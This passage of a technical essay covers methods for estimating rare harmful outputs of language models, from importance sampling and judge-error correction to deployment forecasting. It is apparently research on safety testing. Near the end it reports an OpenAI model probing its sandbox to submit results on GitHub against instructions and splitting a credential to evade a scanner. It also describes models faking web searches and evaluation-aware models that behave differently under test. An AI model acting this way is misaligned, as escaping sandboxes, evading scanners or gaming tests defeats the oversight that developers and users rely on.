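Suppose a model's responses are harmful with probability one in 10,000, and responses drawn from the proposal distribution are harmful half the time, with each harmful response 5,000 times as likely as under the model. Each harmful response then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 draws are harmful, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which is one in 10,000. Its standard error is 4.5% of the true value. Plain sampling would need five million draws to match this precision. With 500 draws, it would produce no harmful responses 95% of the time.

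The variance of the estimate is

(1/k) [Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − p²],

where the sum runs over harmful responses. It would be zero if Q were the model's own distribution restricted to harmful responses, because every draw would then have a weight of exactly p. But building this proposal would require knowing p already. Real weights vary a lot, since each is a product of ratios for single tokens. If the ratio is 5% too high at each of 100 tokens, the weight is 131 times too high.

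A proposal is dangerous if it produces some kinds of harmful response too rarely. Suppose the model gives one kind of harmful response with probability 0.00001 and another with probability 0.00009. The proposal gives the first kind half the time and the second kind once in a million draws. In 1,999 of 2,000 tests with 500 draws each, only the first kind appears, and the estimate is about 0.00001, ten times too low. In the remaining test, one response of the second kind has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to 0.18. The average over all tests is correct, but almost every tester would report a precise and wrong answer. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage.

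Angell and colleagues used a less safe variant of each model as the proposal distribution. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The tester needs the model's weights, so an outsider with only a chat interface can't use the method.

The comparison could not cover the rarest harms because it excluded requests for which none of the 10,000 plain samples was harmful. These made up 26% of the requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for Olmo 3. Importance sampling still gave estimates far too small for plain sampling to check, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4.

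Liu and colleagues tested the same method on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples per run. On three requests, the average of five runs differed from the reference by 31%, 44% and 129%. Their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. These harms were not very rare, with probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Averaging five plain sampling runs of 1,024 samples each would give relative standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so neither method showed an advantage over plain sampling.

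Weighted ensemble sampling draws every token from the model itself, so it needs no proposal distribution. It pauses many partial responses at intervals and groups those that seem equally likely to become harmful. It then copies responses in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, a partial response of weight 0.001 might become 100 copies of weight 0.00001 each. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed.

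On a story-writing task with a small model, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The reported error of 1% means little because the reference value came from about 13 toxic stories in a million and was uncertain by about 28%. The advantage was clearer when the researchers broadened the definition of toxicity after sampling. Under the broadest definition, the reused samples gave errors of 1% to 14%, while two methods with proposal distributions built for the old definition missed about 60% of the probability. Developers often revise what their judges count as harmful, so reusing samples could save a lot of work.

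Yang and colleagues avoided weak reference values by choosing events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For token events rarer than one in ten million, their form of importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. However, with 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically only within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. That is precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but a harmful meaning is harder to define than the presence of a token.

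### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already stated the general problem of estimating the probability that a model's output has some property when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. They called it low probability estimation. In their version, the randomness comes from the prompt. The model always gives its most probable next token, and the task is to estimate how often a random input makes this a particular target token.

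The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the target tokens' probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for inputs leading to the target token. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, does not need to find such inputs. It splits the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part of any vector with the second part of any other. This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of them would produce the target token.

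Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat a baseline that represented plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for inputs that produce the rare output. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A search that finds nothing would wrongly suggest that the probability is zero.

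Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that such zeros are a practical problem. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − log(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits a safety test, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

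They also proposed an estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with probability one in a million can be broken into six steps that each have probability one in ten. This estimator often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tended to overestimate in experiments. But it isn't guaranteed to overestimate, and none of these methods gives an upper bound on the true probability.

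### Lower bounds that are certain

A guarantee in the other direction is possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is exactly the product of the model's token probabilities along the path to it, so it has no sampling error.

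Their algorithm explores branches that seem likely to lead to harm. When the judge labels a partial response harmful, the algorithm adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. Suppose a model starts with "Sure" with probability 0.03, then gives a harmful sentence with probability 0.2. Finding this branch proves that the harm probability is at least 0.006. Other harmful branches can only add to the total, so the bound holds even if the search misses most of them, whereas a 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong.

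The same approach gives no useful upper bound. To show that the harm probability is below one in a million, the algorithm would have to find harmless responses with a total probability of more than 0.999999. A partial response can still turn harmful, so only finished responses count as harmless, and each is extremely improbable. If a typical response had probability 10^−30, a billion of them would account for only 10^−21 of the total probability.

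The researchers gave their method and plain sampling the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The results are for temperature 1.0 and top-k sampling with k = 10.

| Request | Model | Certain lower bound | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive | Phi-4 | 2 × 10^−14 | 0 to 0.26 |
| Ingredients of an explosive | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10^−7 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Software for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 8 × 10^−10 | 0 to 0.09 |
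| How to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 2 × 10^−8 | 0 to 0.10 |

The upper limits of 0.26 and 0.05 correspond to only about 12 and 70 complete responses, so plain sampling had little chance of finding a harmful one. For Llama and the explosive, the true probability could be anywhere between 4 in ten million and 5 in a hundred. The lower bound still proves that the model exceeds a limit of one in ten million. The lower bound for Phi-4 adds almost nothing to what the softmax already implies, which is that the probability is above zero.

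"Certain" here means certain if we accept the judge's verdicts. The method also assumes that once a response is judged harmful, it stays harmful whatever text follows. In three of the four experiments, the judge marked a response as harmful if it contained any of three words, so it would also flag a refusal that mentioned one of them. One response it marked as harmful warned that hacking is illegal and then named a common networking tool.

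### When the judge is wrong

Every method in this section estimates how often the judge flags a response, which is not quite how often the response is harmful. If the true harm probability is θ, the judge flags a share r of harmful responses (its sensitivity) and a share f of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The flagged share is then

rθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose the harm probability is one in 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand. Among a million responses, it flags about 1,009, of which nine are harmful. For a model that never produces harmful responses, it would flag about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32, so the difference of nine is too small to tell the two models apart. False positives therefore limit how small a harm probability the test can detect. Importance sampling doesn't remove this limit, because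 it estimates the same flagged share with fewer draws.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. If 0.1% of views break a rule and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flagged views are false alarms. If the model catches 90% of the real violations, the measured rate is about 0.19%, or 90% too high, because false alarms add about 0.1 percentage points while missed violations subtract only 0.01.

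The effect is even stronger for the share of requests that get at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would put this share at 63% for a model that was never harmful. The judge that Angell and colleagues used was probably better than this, because even if every flagged Olmo response were a false alarm, an error rate of about 2 in 100,000, equal for all requests, would explain the 17.9%. That rate would explain only about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 is harder to believe. It would require a judge that wrongly flags fewer than one in 200 billion of the model's ordinary responses, so importance sampling has more likely missed some flagged responses.

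If the tester knows r and f, the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the formula for θ:

θ = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction for a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its false-positive rate was 3.2%. At these values, the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a rate of 5% to 2.1%. A raw rate of 2% would give a negative number, which a tester would report as zero.

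In practice, r and f are estimated from a calibration set of responses that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both this set and the test set. When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating f. If people label 10,000 harmless responses and the judge wrongly flags ten, the standard error of f is about 3 in 10,000. This is 30 times a harm probability of one in 100,000, and running the judge on more responses does not reduce it. Reducing the standard error to half that harm probability would take about 40 million human labels.

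*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when r and f are close together. An alternative, PPI++, starts from the harm rate that people found in the calibration set and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's flagged shares in the test and calibration sets. This avoids dividing by r − f, but if harm were this rare, a calibration set of ordinary size would usually contain no harmful responses. Lee and colleagues add that such methods can be biased when the test and calibration responses come from different distributions. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as r and f stay the same, which is a strong assumption if, for example, the calibration responses are blunt refusals and the new model's are long, cautious answers.

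A judge that misses most harm makes a model look safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, and estimated that one judge detected about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. If a judge detects a fraction r of harmful responses and flags none of n responses, the bound from the rule of three rises from 3/n to 3/(rn). For 10,000 responses and r = 0.2, the bound is 15 in 10,000. If r is unknown, there is no bound, because a judge that never flags anything would give the same result.

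One partial solution is to report the violations that are certain separately. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, gives the share of runs in which a program can verify a violation as a lower bound. It also gives one estimate that adds the judge's findings and another that corrects those findings for the judge's errors. For example, if a program verifies violations in 2% of runs and the judge flags 10% of the rest, the uncorrected estimate is 11.8%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the corrected estimate is 7.8%.

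People can also review whatever the judge flags. In the example with a million responses, they would read about 1,009 and confirm nine as harmful, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that the harm probability is at least 4 in a million. Finding the harm that the judge missed takes much more reading. If people read 10,000 of the unflagged responses and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would still give an upper bound on missed harm of 3 in 10,000, far above the true rate. A tighter upper bound therefore depends on the judge's sensitivity, which testers can measure only on kinds of harm that people already recognise.

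## From test prompts to deployment

Even with a perfect judge and unlimited samples, a measured harm rate applies only to the prompts in the test. For the invented three-prompt model, changing the mix of prompts raised the rate from 0.38% to 7.3%. Users also send far more prompts than any tester can, and an AI agent may take thousands of steps on a single prompt.

If each prompt's probability of harm stays the same, the average harm rate can change by at most the total variation distance between the test's prompt distribution and the users'. This bound is reassuring only when harm is common. Suppose one test response in 100,000 is harmful, and 0.1% of users' prompts are of a kind missing from the test. The average harm rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, but that would make harm about a hundred times as common as in the test.

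### Scoring stored answers

A test can have the right prompts and still score the wrong responses. Many benchmarks and preference datasets come with fixed responses that someone else wrote or another model generated. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, compares such a static audit with an on-policy one, in which the model writes its own responses. If both use the same prompts and the loss for a response lies between 0 and L, then

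|model's average loss − static average loss| ≤ 2L × TV(P, Q).

Here P is the distribution of prompts paired with the model's own responses, and Q is the distribution of prompts paired with the stored responses. The factor of 2 is needed only for losses that can be negative. With harm labels of 0 and 1, the two harm rates differ by at most the total variation distance. If 1% of the stored responses are harmful and the distance is 0.02, the model's harm rate is at most 3%.

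For free text, however, the distance is usually close to its maximum of 1. Suppose each prompt has two stored responses of a hundred tokens, and the model would write each with probability 10^−20. The distance is then 1 − 2 × 10^−20, so the bound allows any harm rate from 0 to 100%. Razeghi's form of the bound has a factor of 2, so it rules out no harm rate once the distance reaches 0.5.

The stored responses may still resemble the model's in meaning, so a static audit can be informative even though it offers no guarantee. But it can't show how often the model asks a clarifying question, refuses or offers a safer alternative, because those behaviours appear only when the model writes the response itself.

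### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Letting the model answer prompts from real users solves both problems, but a test may still include only a thousand prompts when the deployment will have billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the test prompts with the highest harm probabilities. A prompt's harm probability is informative even if no sampled response is harmful. They forecast three quantities for a deployment with n prompts.

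| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest harm probability among the n prompts |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds a threshold |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful response if the model answers each prompt once |

All three depend on how quickly the highest harm probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues convert each harm probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. They then assume that among the highest scores, the share S of prompts above a given score follows a straight line on a log scale:

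log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. If Q(n) is the corresponding harm probability, this is equivalent to

−log Q(n) = C n^{−c},

with c = −1/a and C = e^{b/a}. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides −log Q(n) by the same factor.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect such a law. If the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape must belong to one of three families. One of them, the Gumbel family, has a tail that is approximately a straight line on this scale. The argument for choosing this family is only an analogy. Keeping the most harmful of n prompts is a crude form of optimisation, and the training losses of language models follow power laws in the amount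 of optimisation. The case for the law therefore depends mainly on how well it predicts.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. In a test of 1,000 prompts, these scores run from roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Suppose the fitted line has a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. The first two rows of the table then describe the test and the last two are forecasts.

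| Number of prompts, n | Harm probability that one prompt in n exceeds | −log₁₀ of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −0.83 and the harm probability is exp(−e^{0.83}), or about 0.1. The worst prompt in the deployment should be about a thousand times as likely to produce a harmful response as the worst test prompt. By the same line, one prompt in 5.4 million has a harm probability above 0.5. If the model answers 100,000 prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 43%. A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would have had only a 0.6% chance of seeing a harmful one.

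The forecast is sensitive to the few scores it is based on. If the level at one in 100 stayed the same but the level at one in 1,000 were 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.011, and if it were 0.001, the forecast would be 0.38.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they calculated the exact probability that the model would respond to each prompt with one specified harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest of these probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

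The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The baseline's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fit.

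The advantage over the baseline was larger for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the baseline. Because one exact sentence is a narrow proxy for harm, the researchers also sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated harm. In this smaller test, the average error in the worst prompt's harm probability was 0.17.

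These tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same distribution and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Angell and colleagues ran an even easier test. They had 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each, used 30% of the resulting prompts to forecast the risk in the other 70%, and found the forecasts reliable. But the forecasts covered a set only 2.3 times the size of the one they were based on, and if the split was random, nearly every request had wordings in both sets.

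The method gives worse results under harder conditions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

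The forecast can fail when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If such prompts make up one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has none 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 has about ten. A line fitted to the scores of other prompts contains no information about the rare ones. This error is especially worrying because it always makes the forecast too low, whereas random noise in the fit usually makes it too high. The effect of noise may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

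A change in the prompt distribution can have the same effect even if it barely changes the average harm rate. Suppose that after the test, a jailbreak that always works starts to appear in one prompt in a million. The average harm rate rises by at most one in a million. But among ten million prompts, the worst one almost certainly has a harm probability of 1, regardless of the test results.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set's, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. A mask blocks the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk. In a game where prompts try to extract a secret password, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and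 made the worst leak much less likely. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs many examples of the rare kinds of prompt, so we can't expect it to help with kinds nobody has anticipated.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer with an existing product can use its conversations as test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with its current model, cuts each off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the unreleased model write the next response. Another model then grades the responses for known misbehaviours, and an automated audit looks for new ones. The share of responses with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will show it. After release, OpenAI measures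 the actual rate with the same grader.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, fabricated facts and lying about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and 5.2 were retrospective. The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the actual rates.

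In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 times in 100,000. The next table compares the simulation with OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, which use prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, and with assuming that each rate will stay the same.

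| Comparison | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Correct direction, smaller changes | 8 of 14 | Difficult prompts: 9 of 14 |
| Closer forecast of GPT-5.4's rate | 6 of 9 | Difficult prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Closer forecast of GPT-5.4's rate | 11 of 20 | No change: 9 of 20 |
| Closer forecast, rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | No change: 3 of 11 |

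The simulation was much better at predicting the direction of large changes, which it got right 84% of the time across all tracked categories, including those without a difficult-prompt test. Three of the six errors for difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the test could not detect a rise or fall in failures.

Over all 20 categories, the simulation's average score was no better than that of a baseline that assumes no change. The simulation did clearly better only in categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where the baseline is necessarily wrong by at least that much. A developer can't identify those categories before release.

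The new misbehaviour in these releases was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The audit of simulated responses would have revealed it before release. This finding is retrospective and covers one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the audit would find others. Calculator hacking also produced the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4, where it was forecast to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses but occurred in 35.2.

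Williams and colleagues traced such errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any difference from the real rates then had to come from the replay environment, such as tools that behaved differently, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering could therefore remove much of the error, at least between similar models. A model with new abilities might attract requests that the old conversations don't contain.

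Replays also can't detect very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Claims about new kinds of misbehaviour require a higher frequency. Williams and colleagues assumed that in their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic they would notice any new behaviour with at least ten examples among 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 responses would appear 20 times on average, and the probability of fewer than ten appearances would be only 0.5%. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million responses would have a 90% chance of not appearing in a million conversations. Importance sampling could help detect rarer harms, but only those that some old conversation can bring out.

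### A public version

Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error for three models was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, which is surprisingly good given that the WildChat data was two to three years old.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The old WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use, although they were written before the behaviour existed. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have completed unfinished work. WildChat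 is therefore a reasonable basis for outside estimates of hateful content, but a poor one for estimating the behaviour of an agent that works with files and websites.

A sample of 100,000 responses has a 95% chance of including a behaviour only if the behaviour occurs in at least about 0.003% of responses. Sheahan and Carroll also needed OpenAI's private data to measure how accurate the public forecasts were. An outsider who applies the method to another company's model can't check the forecasts this way.

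### Failures that come together

The formula for the probability of at least one failure in many draws assumes that the draws are independent, but they often aren't, because users copy prompts from each other. Suppose a model receives a million messages a day and produces one harmful response a day on average. If harmful responses are independent and equally likely every day, about 63% of days have at least one. If they all come from jailbreaks that circulate on one day in a hundred, 99% of days have none and the other 1% have about a hundred each. The average is the same, but in the second case a tester who replays conversations from 50 random days has a 61% chance of missing the problem.

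Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same inputs, which matters when one copy is supposed to catch another's mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had pairs of agents carry out 18,000 missions in which the first agent handed its work to the second. When both ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If each agent fails on 10% of missions, both would fail on 1% if their failures were independent. With a 90% overlap, both fail on 9.5%, so the second agent succeeds on only about one in 19 of the missions where the first fails.

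A bad handoff can make the second agent fail too, so shared weights don't necessarily explain the whole overlap. But using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association. Using a model from another company did not reduce it significantly further.

Different models can still share weaknesses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. One reason is that some cases are hard for all models. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of a model interpreted a teammate's play in the card game Hanabi. Some teammates were harder to interpret than others, and this variation alone was enough to predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. A second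 model used as a monitor may therefore help least on the inputs where the first is most likely to fail.

### Long tasks

Small rates also add up within a single task. If an agent breaks a rule on 0.1% of steps, independently, it does so at least once in about 1% of ten-step tasks, 9.5% of hundred-step tasks and 63% of thousand-step tasks. Keeping the figure for thousand-step tasks below 1% would require a rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

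Steps in a real task are not independent either. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, found that models passed every check, or failed at least four, more often than they would if failures were independent. This clustering means that failures affect fewer tasks, but those tasks go wrong in several ways.

However the steps depend on each other, the chance that they all succeed is at least 1 minus the sum of their failure rates. This bound always holds, but it is often too low to be useful. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, it is 0%, while multiplying the success rates, which assumes independence, gives 32%, and the true figure could be as high as 75%. Bhardwaj and colleagues get better guarantees by also measuring how often agents succeed or fail together. In their four-stage data, adding more of these measurements raised the guaranteed success rate from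 25% to 41%.

A larger difficulty is that the rate per step may depend on how many attempts the model makes. If each attempt to get around a restriction works 0.5% of the time, a model that stops after one attempt almost never succeeds, while one that makes 200 attempts succeeds at least once 63% of the time, so testing the first model would reveal little about the second.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

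In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and submitted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. OpenAI notes that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable even when the outcome is not.

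Replaying old conversations would probably have missed the first case. If the model in the old conversation gave up at the sandbox, replaying that conversation doesn't put the new model in the position of having looked for a way out for an hour. The later steps of a long task depend on the model's own earlier actions, so a test has to let the model take those actions itself. Williams and colleagues have started to do this for coding, using another model to simulate the tools. A GPT-5.4-based judge could not reliably tell the simulated work from real work, but the simulation covered only the final turn of each session.

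OpenAI responded by building new evaluations from the incidents and adding a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was of low severity. The replay is good evidence about those incidents but weaker evidence about new ones. The account shows that the earlier evaluations had a gap, but OpenAI gives no rates, so it is unclear how often the model misbehaved.

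### Average rates and adversarial tests

An average harm rate is useful for decisions about ordinary use, where nobody is choosing prompts to cause harm. It can help a developer decide whether a new model improves on the old one, which faults to fix first and how many incidents to prepare for. For example, if a model gives a hundred million responses a day and invents facts in 0.3% of them, the developer should expect 300,000 such responses a day, and halving the rate would prevent 150,000.

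The same kind of figure is a poor guide to whether a model can safely face determined attackers. A model might help with a biological weapon in one response per hundred million on average but in half of its responses to a particular jailbreak. An attacker who finds the jailbreak needs two attempts on average. Finding such prompts takes a deliberate search, like those red teams run, because replays and random samples are unlikely to include them.

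A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, which may be enough to delay a release if the harm is severe. It doesn't show how often users will cause the failure. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find prompts too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real dangers if it covers the wrong prompts. An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't put an upper bound on harm unless the searchers are at least as capable as the attackers and have tried the same kinds of attack. OpenAI describes its simulation as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests of rare, severe risks.

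Extreme-value forecasts help a developer decide how far to expand a deployment. If the forecast harm probability is 0.01 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 0.1 for the worst of 100,000, the developer might stop at 10,000 and compare the forecast with what has happened. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts in this way during deployment, which would also reveal some changes in what users ask. But this works only if the harms are tolerable when first discovered in use and the developer can still withdraw the model.

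## What behaviour under test cannot distinguish

Testing a model before release is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that can tell the two apart can pass every test and still misbehave often after release. Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this worry in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* as a theorem about what finite testing can identify. The theorem is correct but nearly restates its premises, so its importance depends on how plausible those premises are for real models.

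### The argument

Santos-Grueiro describes a model by its policy, which gives the probability of each response given the conversation so far and any signs of a test. A sign could be a safety notice in the system prompt or the typical format of a benchmark question. A model whose responses depend on such signs is "evaluation-aware". The term covers both a model that has overfitted to the look of benchmarks and one that pursues different objectives in tests and in use, and it does not imply self-awareness here.

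The argument has three premises.

1. A test reaches only a finite set of conversations.
2. The possible policies include some that respond to signs of a test.
3. The space of possible policies is rich enough to contain two that agree on every conversation in the test but differ elsewhere.

The probability of a test record depends on how the tester chooses messages and how the policy responds to them. Two policies that agree throughout the test therefore give every possible record the same probability, and no method of analysing the record can tell them apart better than chance. The indistinguishability set of a policy contains all the policies that produce the same distribution of test records. Passing a test shows at most that a model is in the same set as a well-behaved policy. (Even this would take unlimited samples, since a finite number can't separate a harm probability of zero from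 a tiny one.)

Suppose a test consists of one request, written in a standard test format, for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords. The table shows the harm probabilities of three policies for this request and for two inputs outside the test.

| Input | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password email, test format | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Password email, ordinary message | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
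| Forged invoice, ordinary message | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three policies are in the same indistinguishability set. If a tester considers only A and B, and thinks A is 99 times as likely as B before the test, the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million responses. The 1% chance of B raises the expected probability of harm for the ordinary password request from 0.001 to about 0.003.

Adding that request to the test would remove B from the set, because B would give 50 harmless responses in a row only about once in 70,000 tests. C would remain. Testing the invoice request would remove C too, but not policies that fail on other requests.

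Santos-Grueiro also simulates two agents that cross a grid containing lava. The test layouts always have guardrails, while the deployment layouts have them only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed nine times and the second eight times. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48.4%.

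### Finiteness and evaluation awareness

The first premise is true of all testing. Suppose a model could answer each of 20 untested prompts either well or badly. More than a million combinations of answers (2^20) would fit any test record, and only one of them consists entirely of good answers. A tester who thought every combination equally likely would learn nothing about these prompts from the tested ones. Engineers can learn from load tests on a bridge because they know enough about materials to rule out most of the ways it could behave differently under an untested load.

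The proof doesn't require evaluation awareness, because policies A and C are indistinguishable under the original test and neither responds to the test's format. The proof depends almost entirely on the third premise, since the conclusion follows immediately once two such policies exist.

Evaluation awareness can hide even common failures from a tester who samples prompts at random. Random sampling is the usual remedy for having only finitely many test prompts. If the prompts are drawn at random from real use and the model responds as it would there, enough harmless responses put a low upper limit on the average probability of harm. Many policies would still fit the test results, but one that often causes harm in use would almost certainly have failed. C could therefore pass only if requests for forged invoices were rare. But if the tester put every prompt into the test format, B could pass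 even if requests for password emails were common.

### The Llama demonstration

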